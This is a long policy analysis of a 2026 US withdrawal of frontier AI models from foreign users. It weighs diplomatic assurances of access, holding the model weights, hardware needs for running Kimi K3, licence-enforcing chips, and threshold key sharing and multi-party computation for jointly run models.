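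The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000. The decision was unilateral, a later president could have reversed it, and the government had pledged nothing that it would forfeit in that case. In 2007 the government announced that it would buy the next generation of satellites without the feature that degraded the signal. This made the assurance depend partly on the government being unable to degrade the signal, rather than only on its choosing not to, although the military could still deny GPS in a particular region by other means.

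The United States voluntarily stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal, but this did not persuade European governments that they could do without a system of their own, and they built Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Galileo and its Russian and Chinese counterparts together cost tens of billions of dollars, and argue that the mere possibility of being denied access was enough to bring about this spending, though distrust was not Europe's only motive.

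GPS users had advantages that a country relying on an AI agreement would lack. A satellite broadcasts to everyone below it, so denying the ordinary civilian signal over Europe would also have affected American aircraft, ships and companies there. This gave the United States a reason not to cut Europe off, without anyone having to negotiate it. A provider of hosted AI can cut off one customer and keep serving the others. Europe could also keep using GPS while it built Galileo.

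Woodward and Rogoyski think private ownership also makes a promise of access less credible for AI than for GPS. The US government runs GPS itself, while frontier models belong to private firms that have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government. They add that the developers have borrowed and raised so much money that some could fail or change hands, and a country that had been promised access would then need the new owner to honour that promise.

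### The assurances of 2026

American officials began offering reassurance within days of the June withdrawal. At the G7 summit in Evian, leaders discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to three unnamed diplomats quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Most of the conversation was with Commerce Secretary Lutnick on the sidelines of a dinner on 15 June. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. A White House official said only that the president's team had an open line of communication with allies.

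India received something more definite. On 24 June its information technology secretary, S. Krishnan, met Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, in Washington. According to Hindustan Times' *After Anthropic curbs, US reassures India on tech access*, Krishnan told reporters afterwards that the Americans had said "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". He called this an assurance but said India would have to wait and see how it worked in practice. Financial Express' *Pax Silica Summit* instead reports him as saying that access would not be an issue "for trusted partners".

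Helberg was more guarded in public, calling the discussions sensitive and saying that the United States intended to continue a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models. The public evidence for the assurance is therefore mainly the recipient's account of a private meeting. Krishnan and Helberg met around a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. Officials described the initiative as a pact for economic and military security rather than a trade agreement, according to ETV Bharat's *Assured That Access To AI Tech Once Provided Will Not Be Cut-Off* (2026).

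The words "once it is provided" limit the assurance considerably, because the United States can still withhold any model it has not yet supplied. *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026) reports that Indian government sources told the news agency ANI on 30 June that Washington was working on an approval process and wanted restrictions in place before wide distribution. This did not contradict what Krishnan had heard. Accounts differ on how much access India already had, but according to Hindustan Times, Indian organisations gained access to Mythos Preview for cybersecurity testing in early June. An opinion article in ABP Live, *America's AI Kill Switch And The Quest For Digital Sovereignty*, argued that the need for such an assurance already showed how exposed India was, and that Washington wanted partners in a common system while keeping the authority to restrict them.

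Britain's experience that autumn helps show how far a close ally can rely on established practice. In late September the White House asked American developers to stop giving unreleased models to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them for dangerous capabilities. The administration reasoned that the developers were American and that the United States should test their systems first. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that the companies did not object and that Anthropic limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1. The administration reversed itself after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters relayed in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026).

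This time the companies complied with a government request that had no legal order behind it. They apparently thought they had more to lose by refusing their own government than by disappointing a foreign one. The reversal within weeks suggests that an ally with good connections in Washington can make a restriction harder to maintain, but a country without them could not count on the same result.

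Two multilateral declarations followed in November. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text of the Paris Declaration of 10 November, which affirms a shared interest in advanced AI that is "widely available to all". Five days later the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, signed the San Francisco Declaration under Pax Silica. Its preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" and of joint efforts against economic coercion, according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

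An interest in wide availability does not oblige a particular provider to keep serving a particular country. The San Francisco signatories also planned working groups on five proposed subjects: innovation policy; adoption; supply-chain cooperation; safe harbours and supply-chain hubs; and security. The supply-chain group could take up continuity of access to models. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* describes the real test as whether partners' access to hardware such as chips, minerals and energy infrastructure changes in practice. As of December 2026, no government appears to have published a binding guarantee not to withdraw another country's access to a frontier model.

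## The argument that only possession of the weights is credible

After the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, several European politicians concluded that a country cannot rely on a model that somebody else runs. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug whatever infrastructure they control. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. Nolan (2026) reports these remarks, along with calls for European models, in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. A beneficiary has agreed not to build its own frontier model, so it can have one that the provider cannot cut off only if the provider hands over the weights.

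The argument for insisting on the weights has four premises:

1. Whoever runs a model can stop it.
2. Over the life of a long agreement, some crisis will make stopping it attractive.
3. No court can compel a powerful state to resume the service.
4. Once the beneficiary has a readable copy of the weights, nobody can recall it.

The conclusion is that only possession guarantees access. How much each premise matters depends on what "guarantees" means. If a guarantee is an arrangement that nobody else can end, the conclusion follows from the premises about stopping and recalling a model, and it would hold even if there were no crises and the courts were excellent. If a guarantee only has to make a cutoff acceptably unlikely, the premises about crises and courts matter, but as they stand they are too weak to support the conclusion.

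### Testing the premises

Whoever runs a model can stop it, and so can some people who don't run it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that firms using Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the duty to comply fell on the model's supplier, not the platforms. But the operator may be a group. If five states run a model together, they can stop it jointly, but one of them may not be able to stop it alone.

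The American government seems to accept this premise when it is the customer. In a June 2026 memorandum, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the president told the national-security agencies to use several suppliers and keep operational control of the systems their missions depend on. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed a similar arrangement in October 2025 that would let the government operate frontier AI outside the constraints of the large cloud companies. The paper argues that the Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic over military uses would not arise if the government controlled the weights.

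The premise that some crisis will come is a forecast, and it is more plausible the longer the agreement lasts. If the provider has a 2 per cent chance each year of facing a serious temptation to cut the country off, the chance of at least one in twenty years is about 33 per cent. At 5 per cent a year it is about 64 per cent. The premise is therefore too strong for a five-year agreement but reasonable for one with no end date. Even then, it establishes only that the provider will be tempted. Whether the provider gives in depends on how much a cutoff would harm it, as in the model of credibility above. Crises also pass, and a country that can manage for a month without its best model would have come through the eighteen days of June 2026 fairly well.

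The premise about courts is mostly right. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled for Nicaragua in a case over American support for the Contra rebels. The United States had already withdrawn from the proceedings, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Courts in the provider's own country constrain that country's government more, because it usually obeys them, but they are slow and tend to defer on national security. They also need specifics to examine, and Anthropic said that the letter it received in June gave no specific details of the security concern. Britain and the European Union responded to the directive by lobbying for exemptions. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*, reports at the time indicated that the Trump administration would not heed the British requests.

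A promise can, however, be credible without a court to enforce it. A provider may keep serving a beneficiary because stopping would idle its data centres or frighten off its other partners. The argument that only possession is credible must therefore also assume that such losses will never be large enough to deter a provider from stopping. Its defenders could argue for this assumption, since a government that feared a war might accept almost any loss. But the weakness of courts does not establish this claim about how governments weigh losses.

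Nobody can physically recall a readable copy of the weights. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, describe this as a problem for developers, who lose direct control over a model's use once they release its weights. A provider can still demand that the beneficiary delete the file, or impose sanctions until it does. But the beneficiary decides whether to give in, and the model keeps running in the meantime.

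This protection begins only when the weights are delivered. A promise to hand them over next year is tempting to break for the same reasons as a promise to keep a service running. Rozenshtein pointed out that export law also gives the American government a stronger legal basis for blocking a delivery of weights than for blocking a hosted model's answers. A beneficiary that chooses possession for its credibility should therefore want the weights before it makes any concession it cannot easily reverse.

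### Degrees of possession

A country can hold a model's weights without being able to use them freely. The table compares how well five things a country might hold would protect it from the forms of cutoff described earlier. Only the last three count as possession.

| What the beneficiary holds | Does it survive full denial or exclusion by nationality? | Does it survive throttling? | Does it survive refusal of certain uses? | Does it survive freezing or the loss of future models? |
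|---|---|---|---|---|
| An encrypted file, with the key elsewhere | No, unless the key holders release the key | No | No | No |
| A file that runs only with the owner's permission | No, because the owner can stop giving permission | No | Partly, if the owner cannot read the questions | No |
| A readable file | Only after the beneficiary finds hardware and engineers | Only after it finds them | Only after it finds them | No |
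| A readable file with hardware and staff | Yes, for as long as the hardware lasts | Yes, up to the capacity of its own machines | Yes, since it can remove filters and retrain the model | No, though it keeps the version it has |
| All of these, with a right to future versions | Yes, for as long as the hardware lasts | Yes, up to the capacity of its own machines | Yes | Only for versions the provider has already delivered |

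In a cutoff, an encrypted file is useless without the key. If the key ever arrives, the file saves time because the beneficiary does not have to wait for a download or negotiate an export.

A readable copy of the weights protects a country from having its use restricted, but not from having received the wrong file. A provider could deliver a weaker version than the one it sells at home, or one trained to perform badly on certain subjects. The beneficiary can test its own copy as much as it likes, which a hosted customer cannot, but tests may miss a deliberately hidden flaw. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes an attempt to build a fully open search system, warns that weights alone may not give an organisation the level of control it wants, and that it can be hard to judge whether a model behaves consistently with the organisation's values. Its remedy is control over the whole life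 of the model, including training, which a beneficiary has given up for frontier models.

A right to future versions is again only a promise, because nobody can deliver a model that does not exist yet. The agreement can limit the damage by requiring prompt delivery, for example within a month of finishing each new version. A beneficiary cut off during a dispute would then usually be about one version behind.

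### A file that needs the owner's permission

Cheng and colleagues propose distributing models so that users run them on their own machines but need the owner's permission for each question. They call this OML, for open-access, monetizable and loyal, where "loyal" means the model enforces the owner's policies.

When a user wants to ask a question, their machine computes a short code from the question and sends it to the owner. If the owner approves, the owner uses a secret key to make a token valid only for that question. The user then enters the question and the token into the local copy of the model. The answer is almost the same as the original model's if the token is valid, but too poor to be useful otherwise.

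Simply wrapping the model in a program that checks the token before running it would not work, because anyone who can read the program can delete the check. The developer must therefore build the check so deeply into the model's calculations that removing it would cost about as much as training the model again. Cheng and colleagues prove that this is possible if a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation works for the model. The technique scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it started as. Cryptographers know how to do this in theory, but no existing method is close to practical for a large language model.

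The paper also proves that no such scheme is perfectly secure against a user with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, since the user could train a substitute on the answers. A sufficient number of answers, N, satisfies

N ≥ C(d + log(1/δ))/ε²,

where C is a constant, d measures the complexity of the model, ε is the average squared error the user will tolerate, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. Halving the tolerated error roughly quadruples the number of answers. For a model with trillions of weights d would be enormous, so a beneficiary could not count on escaping this way.

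OML 1.0, the system Cheng and colleagues built, is much weaker. It puts fingerprints into the model so that the owner can recognise unauthorised use, and it relies on financial penalties to discourage such use. They describe the result as "next-day security", because the owner catches a violation after it has happened.

OML 1.0 is the weaker scheme, but it is better for a beneficiary than a perfected OML file would be. With a perfected file, the owner could end access by refusing to issue tokens, much as if it were hosting the model. The beneficiary would gain some privacy, and the owner could not secretly replace the model with a worse one. With OML 1.0, a beneficiary that had been cut off would be close to possessing the model, because it could keep running the file and accept a penalty fixed in advance.

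### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 shows how far a readable file is from a working service. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each in a format called MXFP4, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. Part of the difference comes from the format, which adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, and the rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot keeps at higher precision.

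To answer questions at a useful speed, the weights have to be held in the fast memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so the weights alone would fill nearly twenty H100s. Hyperstack, a cloud company, needed 32 because the usual method of splitting a model across chips requires the number of chips to divide evenly into certain dimensions of the model, here 96 and 7,168. Twenty-four chips could have held the weights, but 7,168 is not divisible by 24.

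Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model with a widely used free program, specifies at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips or eight comparable ones from AMD, and several machines to handle real traffic. The cloud company Lambda used 16 accelerators for its tests. Moonshot recommends 64 or more, because the model runs more efficiently when many chips share fast connections.

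| Installation | Accelerators | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's minimum | 8 GB300, or 8 AMD MI350X or MI355X | Running the model at all |
| Lambda | 16 | Performance tests |
| Hyperstack | 32 H100 | A working demonstration |
| Moonshot's recommendation | 64 or more | Efficient service |

Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a cluster of 100,000 processors work out to $30,000 to $50,000 and 1.3 to 1.8 kilowatts per processor. At those rates, 64 processors would cost two to three million dollars and draw around 100 kilowatts. A small installation might cost more per processor, but almost any state could afford one. But Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for government and critical services would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

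Renting the chips is cheaper at first. Hyperstack paid $64 an hour for its 32 chips, which would come to about $560,000 for a year of continuous use. Moonshot's hosted service charges $15 per million output tokens, so, ignoring input charges, a country would have to generate about 4.3 million tokens an hour before renting the chips became cheaper than using that service. But the $64 is a spot price, which cloud companies offer on spare capacity that they can take back at short notice. A country that runs its copy on rented machines still depends on an operator who can stop them, even though it could move the file elsewhere.

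The installation also needs people who can fix it. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a report by someone who ran the model on two machines with eight chips each, says that vLLM failed on this hardware because of a memory bug, while a rival program worked. Most of the official instructions assumed newer chips. An engineer might need a few days to solve such a problem, but a ministry without engineers could not use the weights at all. A beneficiary should therefore practise running its copy while the provider is still willing to help.

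These are the hardware requirements of Kimi K3, whose weights anyone has been able to download since 27 July 2026. Moonshot itself says the model trails Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance. The developers of those closed models have not published how large the models are, so a beneficiary promised a copy of one would have to find out what hardware it needs before judging the copy's value.

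### Do inference costs make the weights less valuable?

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that holding weights may become less useful as models do more of their work at the time of answering. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, starts from the fact that developers can improve a model's answers either by training it with more computing power or by letting it reason for longer on each question. He offers a rough rule:

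effective size = training compute + 0.7 × inference compute,

with each term counted in factors of ten. Suppose developers stop increasing training and instead use 100 times as much computing power for each answer. That is two factors of ten, which count as 1.4, so the model performs as if it had received about 25 times as much training. But whoever runs it pays 100 times as much per answer.

Ord argues that under those conditions, someone who stole the weights would save only the cost of training. They would still have to pay for inference, which would be most of the total cost for anyone using the model on the scale of a leading provider. Open-weight models would become less attractive for the same reason. The argument applies equally to a beneficiary that receives its copy legally.

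Events since then support Ord only in part. Kimi K3 does reason at length, and Moonshot set it to maximum effort by default at launch. But training has continued to scale up, whereas in his scenario it does not. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and projections of one to three billion dollars per model by late 2027. A holder of the weights still avoids an expense that most countries could not afford.

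Developers have also found ways to make inference cheaper. Kimi K3 consists largely of 896 groups of weights called experts, and it selects 16 of them for each token. It therefore uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights, or under 4 per cent, to produce each token. The chips must hold the whole model in memory, but they do far less arithmetic than its size suggests.

Ord treats separately the case where developers use the extra inference during training, for example to produce better training data. The developer then pays for it once and the benefit ends up in the weights, which makes a copy of them more valuable. Both kinds of scaling seem to be under way, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a closed model's ability comes from each.

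High inference costs are also a weak reason to prefer hosted access, because the provider must pass them on to its customers. A large provider can keep its chips busier, since it can serve one country while it is night in another. But when computing power is short, it can also decide to serve somebody else first. A country that owns 64 accelerators has little capacity, but it can reserve all of it for defending its hospitals and power grid. Ord's argument matters much more to a country that wants to give every schoolchild an AI tutor.

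### Dependence through chips and licences

A country that holds the weights still depends on whoever makes its chips. India had more than 38,000 accelerators in its national AI programme by the time of the June 2026 directive, most of them from Nvidia. Business Today asked analysts whether Washington could cut these off too. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research thought that contracts protected the installed chips and that nobody was likely to switch them off overnight, but he could not rule out restrictions imposed through software. Pareekh Jain, who runs a consultancy, thought the greater danger was losing future chips, updates and technical support.

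Software adds a less obvious dependence. The version of vLLM for Kimi K3 needs a recent Nvidia driver, the program a computer uses to control its Nvidia chips. A country that had lost access to Nvidia's updates a year earlier might need a lot of extra work to run a newly delivered model. A system already running on an isolated network would be unaffected.

Chips also wear out. Suppose a country buys 96 accelerators to run a model that needs 64. If 5 per cent of those still working fail each year, it could keep the full service going for nearly eight years without replacing any. At 10 per cent, it could do so for just under four. These failure rates are invented, but they show why spare chips are a good use of money for a country that expects trouble.

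A chip that needs a renewable licence would be far more dangerous. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes chips that could enforce international agreements on AI. Each accelerator would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a small secure processor that controls everything going in and out. The processor could, for example, require a firmware update every three months and block the accelerator if none arrived. Breaking open the enclosure would permanently disable the chip.

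Petrie and colleagues designed this mechanism to keep rules up to date, and in 2024 it was a proposal with a prototype under construction. But it would also let whoever signs the updates shut down a model even if the beneficiary holds all its weights. The beneficiary would have up to three months' warning, which is better than the abrupt shutdown that Anthropic's customers faced but does not guarantee continued access. A state that has accepted limits on its AI is also the most likely to have chips like these, since other members of the agreement would want to verify its compliance.

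The proposal includes two safeguards. An update could require signatures from k of n authorised parties, so that no single government could impose a new rule, but this does not help if several of them refuse to sign anything. The chips could also be permanently able to revert to a basic set of rules, such as a maximum number of connected chips. This second safeguard is much more valuable to a beneficiary because it needs nobody's consent. The beneficiary would have to make sure that the maximum was high enough, since a limit of 16 would rule out the 64-chip installation that Moonshot recommends. It should also refuse the proposal's option of encrypting the weights so that they work only on particular chips, because it would then not have a readable copy.

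Governments can interfere with open-weight models too. Woodward and Rogoyski describe reports from July 2026 that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese ones. They advise countries to store the weights locally, because a government can close a download site as easily as a hosted service.

### Slow losses and sudden ones

A model also becomes outdated. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that trend held, then two years after delivery others could train a model as good as the beneficiary's copy with an eighth of the original computing power, and the best models would be well ahead of it. The beneficiary can retrain its copy for local languages or new tasks, at a cost that Woodward and Rogoyski put in the single-digit millions of dollars per model, but larger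 improvements may require more training than the limits it has accepted allow.

This hardly matters for some purposes, since a model that can summarise medical records this year will still be able to do so in 2030. But it matters a great deal for cyber defence, because attackers will have newer models.

Critics of possession can fairly say that a country with the weights still depends on others. The best reply is that such a country loses capability slowly. Ministries using a hosted model must stop work the evening the provider switches it off, but a country whose provider withholds chips or new versions still has a working AI the next morning, which falls behind newer models over months or years. The government can use that time to negotiate, buy chips elsewhere or begin building the power supply for a programme of its own. Woodward and Rogoyski make a similar point about withdrawals in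 general, that a country with a tested fallback has its capability degraded instead of removed.

Because the harm comes slowly, the threat is also less useful to the provider. A government that wants a tariff concession by next month gains little from a measure that starts to hurt in two years. Possession therefore reduces both the damage from a cutoff and the temptation to impose one. But the provider keeps some leverage, because a beneficiary that badly wants the next model may give way on a tariff to get it, even though its existing copy still works.

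### When a copy is worth more than hosted access

The earlier model can show how high the risk of a cutoff must be before possession becomes the better choice. Hosted access is worth 100 to the beneficiary if it continues and −60 if the provider cuts it off, so with a chance π of a cutoff its expected value is 100 − 160π. Suppose possession is worth 70 for certain. It is worth less than uninterrupted hosted access because the country must pay for its own machines and its copy ages. Possession is better when

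70 > 100 − 160π,

which means when π is above 0.1875.

In the earlier example, π was 0.3 without a hostage, which made hosted access worth 52, so the beneficiary should have preferred the copy. The hostage lowered π to 0.15 and raised the value of hosted access to 76, more than the copy was worth. If these numbers are roughly right, a promise backed by something the provider would hate to lose can be worth more than possession.

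The result depends heavily on the value of 70 assigned to possession. If Ord is right and inference costs reduce the value of a copy to 50, possession is better only when π exceeds 0.3125. If the copy is nearly as good as the hosted service, at 90, the threshold falls to 0.0625. The assumption that possession yields 70 for certain is also generous. If there is a one in four chance that trouble with chips reduces its value to 30, its expected value falls to 60 and the threshold rises to 0.25.

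A cautious government might give extra weight to the worst outcome. If it counts a cutoff as −120 instead of −60, hosted access is worth 100 − 220π, which is 67 when π is 0.15, slightly less than the copy. The argument that only possession will do is sound for a government that would accept no risk of losing access overnight, since it would take the copy however small π is. Other governments would want to know whether several states running a model together could keep the chance of a cutoff below about 19 per cent.

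## Who can stop a model whose weights are never reassembled

States that run a model together risk having the weights stolen or the service stopped. A provider cares mostly about secrecy, which is protection against theft, while a beneficiary cares mostly about availability, which is protection against stoppage. Either can exist without the other. If everyone loses the key to an encrypted model, its weights stay secret but nobody can use them, whereas weights on a public download site are easy to get but not secret.

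### Release and blocking

Suppose a provider splits the key to a model's weights among n holders so that any t of them can release it. The arrangement can spare n − t holders, so a group that wants to prevent a release needs one member more than that. The blocking group, the smallest number of holders whose refusal stops the system, therefore has n − t + 1 members. Adding the two numbers gives

t + (n − t + 1) = n + 1.

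If the number of holders is fixed, requiring one more holder for release means one fewer is needed to block it. Adding a holder raises the sum of these two numbers by one, so the designers must choose whether to make release or blocking harder.

In a 3-of-5 arrangement, any three holders can release the key and any three can block its release. In a 5-of-7 arrangement, release takes five holders but blocking still takes only three, so adding two holders improves only secrecy. The beneficiary is a little worse off, because there are 35 possible blocking groups of three among seven holders, but only ten among five.

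If each holder cooperates with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least t of them cooperate is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = t to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k holders from n. With p at 0.9, a request succeeds 99.1 per cent of the time in 3-of-5 and 97.4 per cent of the time in 5-of-7. That difference hardly matters to a beneficiary that needs the key once. If the holders must renew their consent every month, all twelve requests have to succeed, and the chance of an unbroken year is about 90 per cent for 3-of-5 and 73 per cent for 5-of-7.

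| Arrangement | Holders needed to release | Holders needed to block | Chance that one request succeeds | Chance of an unbroken year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 | 99.95% | 99.4% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 99.1% | 90% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 59% | 0.2% |
| 4-of-7 | 4 | 4 | 99.7% | 97% |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | 97.4% | 73% |

The 0.9 chance that each holder cooperates in a given month is invented, and the results depend heavily on it. If each holder refused only one month in a hundred, both 3-of-5 and 5-of-7 would have a better than 99.9 per cent chance of a year without a failed month. At 0.9, the 3-of-5 group has about a 19 per cent chance of at least one failed month in two years, which is roughly the risk at which the beneficiary in the earlier example preferred a copy of the weights. This comparison somewhat overstates the group's disadvantage, because one failed month is milder than the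 permanent cutoff in that example.

The calculation is also too optimistic because it treats every refusal as temporary, when a holder could destroy its piece of the key and be unable to take part again. After two such losses, a 3-of-5 arrangement needs all three remaining holders, and any one of them can block it. The agreement should therefore specify how the remaining holders will issue pieces to replacements, which they would have to do while enough of them are still willing.

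### Holders who act together

Allied governments are likely to refuse together. Suppose three of the holders always make the same decision, cooperating nine times in ten, while the rest still decide independently. These three can block either 3-of-5 or 5-of-7 by themselves. The chance of an unbroken year falls to 28 per cent in 3-of-5 and 27 per cent in 5-of-7, so the difference between them nearly disappears. The provider would still prefer 5-of-7, because the three allies would need two more holders to release the key, whereas in 3-of-5 they could release it alone.

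A 4-of-7 arrangement does better, with a 66 per cent chance of an unbroken year, because the three allies need a fourth holder to block it. In general, to withstand a bloc of b allied holders, an arrangement needs t > b, so that the bloc cannot release the key alone, and n − t + 1 > b, so that it cannot block release alone. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 2b + 1. A bloc of three therefore requires at least seven holders, and with exactly seven, t must be four. A beneficiary should therefore work out how many holders would side with the provider in a dispute before considering the total number.

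The beneficiary can also hold a piece itself. In a 3-of-5 scheme it would then need only two of the other four holders, which raises the chance of a year of uninterrupted access from 90 to 96 per cent if the holders decide independently. Any three of those four could still cut it off together. A beneficiary that held three pieces would need no other holder, which amounts to possessing the weights.

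### How several computers run a model on shares

In multi-party computation, the question of who can block a calculation arises every time one is run. *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) describes a three-stage method: sharing out the secret numbers, calculating on the shares, and sending the shares of the result to whoever should receive it.

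Suppose the provider wants to share a weight of 4 among three nodes so that any two could rebuild it. It picks a random slope, say 2, and draws the line 4 + 2x. Node 1 gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 6, node 2 gets its height at x = 2, which is 8, and node 3 gets 10. Two nodes together could draw the line and read off the 4 at x = 0, but one node alone cannot, because a line through its single point could have any height at x = 0. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a prime number, so that a single share reveals nothing. The beneficiary shares its input, 3, in the same way, using the line 3 + 5x, and the nodes get 8, 13 and 18.

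To add the weight and the input, each node adds its own two shares, which gives 14, 21 and 28. These lie on the line 7 + 7x, which starts at 7, the correct sum. The nodes don't need to exchange any messages for this. To multiply the weight and the input, each node multiplies its two shares, which gives 48, 104 and 180. These lie on the curve 12 + 26x + 10x², which starts at 12, the correct product. It takes three points to determine this curve instead of the two needed for a line, so the nodes exchange messages to replace it with a new random line that also starts at 12. They can then continue with the next multiplication. A language model needs billions of these steps for each token, along with some other functions that are harder to compute on shares.

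Only the beneficiary receives the shares of the result, so a node that follows the rules learns neither the question nor the answer. The nodes can refuse to serve the beneficiary altogether, but they cannot single out its questions about cyber defence. If the provider insisted on a safety filter, the nodes would have to run it as part of the joint computation, and the beneficiary could ask to agree on the filter's rules beforehand.

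### When the remaining nodes can finish

In the example, node 3 can stop the multiplication by leaving, because two points are not enough to determine the curve. Ben-Or and colleagues proved that a larger group can complete any computation as long as fewer than a third of its nodes are faulty, even if the faulty nodes go silent, lie and conspire. The faulty nodes also learn nothing they should not. With seven nodes, the method tolerates two faulty ones. Ben-Or and colleagues also proved that no method can tolerate a third or more in general if the nodes have only private channels to one another and secrecy must hold against unlimited computing power.

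The following year, Rabin and Ben-Or's *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* raised the limit on faulty nodes to just under half by adding a broadcast channel, which ensures that every node receives the same message, and accepting a tiny chance of error. Seven nodes can then tolerate three faulty ones. It takes four nodes to rebuild the weights and four to stop the service. These add up to eight, or n + 1, which is the best that the sum for key holders allows.

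Cryptographers call this property guaranteed output delivery. Systems that have it need not be much slower than those with weaker guarantees. In *SWIFT*, Koti, Pancholi and colleagues (2020) built a three-server machine-learning system that delivers its output whatever one faulty server does. They reported that it ran as fast as the best earlier three-server system, which lacked the guarantee.

The guarantee depends on proofs that assume most nodes keep following the rules, and no protocol can make a government do that. The proofs also assume that the channels between the nodes work, so a state that cuts the cables can stop a computation that would have survived its node's refusal to take part.

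Rabin and Ben-Or also pointed out that if one of three nodes goes silent, the other two can pool everything they hold and finish the work themselves. In the example above, nodes 1 and 2 would keep the service running by reading the weight. A provider would be unlikely to accept this, since its own refusal, or a power failure at one node, would expose the model. Rabin and Ben-Or suggested designing the system to keep its secrets from a coalition one larger than the number of nodes expected to fail. Tolerating a single failure would then take at least five nodes.

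Some later four-party systems had a similar weakness. According to Dalskov, Escudero and Keller in *Fantastic Four*, these systems guaranteed an output by handing the whole computation to one party that the others had identified as honest. They thought this would put users off, and they showed how four parties could guarantee an output without it. A beneficiary and a provider could easily agree on "guaranteed output" while having different designs in mind, so the agreement should say whether anyone gets to read the weights after a failure.

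### Why half the nodes is the limit

*Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) showed that the guarantee fails in general once half the nodes may be faulty. It considered two computers that exchange messages to agree on a random bit. At every point, each has a default bit that it would settle on if the other stopped responding. These default bits are unrelated at the start and agree by the end, so at some stage one computer must have information about the outcome before the other does. A cheater who controls that computer can check its default bit and quit early if it isn't the one they want.

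Cleve proved that after r rounds of messages some such cheater can bias the other computer's bit by at least

ε/(4r + 1),

where ε measures how much more often than chance the two computers agree. If they always agree, ε is ½. With 100 rounds, the bias is then at least 0.12 percentage points. This is small, but more rounds reduce it only slowly. The result extends to larger groups, because one can treat each half of the group as a single computer.

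Cleve's theorem about biased coins rules out any general method of guaranteeing a correct output when half the nodes are faulty, since such a method would also have to work for coin flips. It does not directly show that half the nodes can halt a model, and some computations are exceptions. *Secure Multiparty Computation with Partial Fairness* (2010) notes that two parties can compute some functions with complete fairness, and that nobody had yet worked out which functions allow this without an honest majority.

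Suppose four states share a model, each running one node, and two of them disagree with the other two. If either pair can run the model alone, it needs no consent from the other, and the four states no longer control the weights jointly. If neither pair can run it alone, either can stop the service. Better software cannot change this, but a fifth node belonging to another party could.

### Protocols that stop when one node misbehaves

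Many systems do not try to guarantee an output. *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (Cohen, Haitner and colleagues, 2021) sets out the main levels of protection, which differ in what a misbehaving node can do to the others.

| Level of protection | What misbehaving nodes can do |
|---|---|
| Full security, or guaranteed output delivery | They cannot stop the honest nodes from getting the result |
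| Fairness | They can stop the computation, but only before they have learned anything from it |
| Security with identifiable abort | They can stop it even after seeing their own output, but the honest nodes learn the identity of at least one culprit |
| Security with abort | They can stop it even after seeing their own output, and the honest nodes may not learn who did it |

SPDZ, a widely used family of protocols, keeps its secrets even if all the nodes but one conspire. This makes it attractive to a provider that can run one node itself, since it need not trust anyone else. But rebuilding the weights then takes all n nodes, so a single node can block it. SPDZ also offers only security with abort. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications* (2025) explains that the nodes abandon the computation when they detect misbehaviour, and it may never finish. One government could therefore end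 the service by sending a false value or switching off its machine. *Information-theoretic security without an honest majority* (2007) treats this weakness as the trade-off for tolerating any number of corrupt participants, since in some cases a single one can make the protocol abort.

If most nodes are honest, identifying the node that caused a failure helps a good deal, because the others can exclude it and run the computation again. Cohen and colleagues explain that this takes at most one more attempt than there are faulty nodes. Without an honest majority, excluding a node does not work in general, and in a system like SPDZ the others cannot continue without the excluded node's shares.

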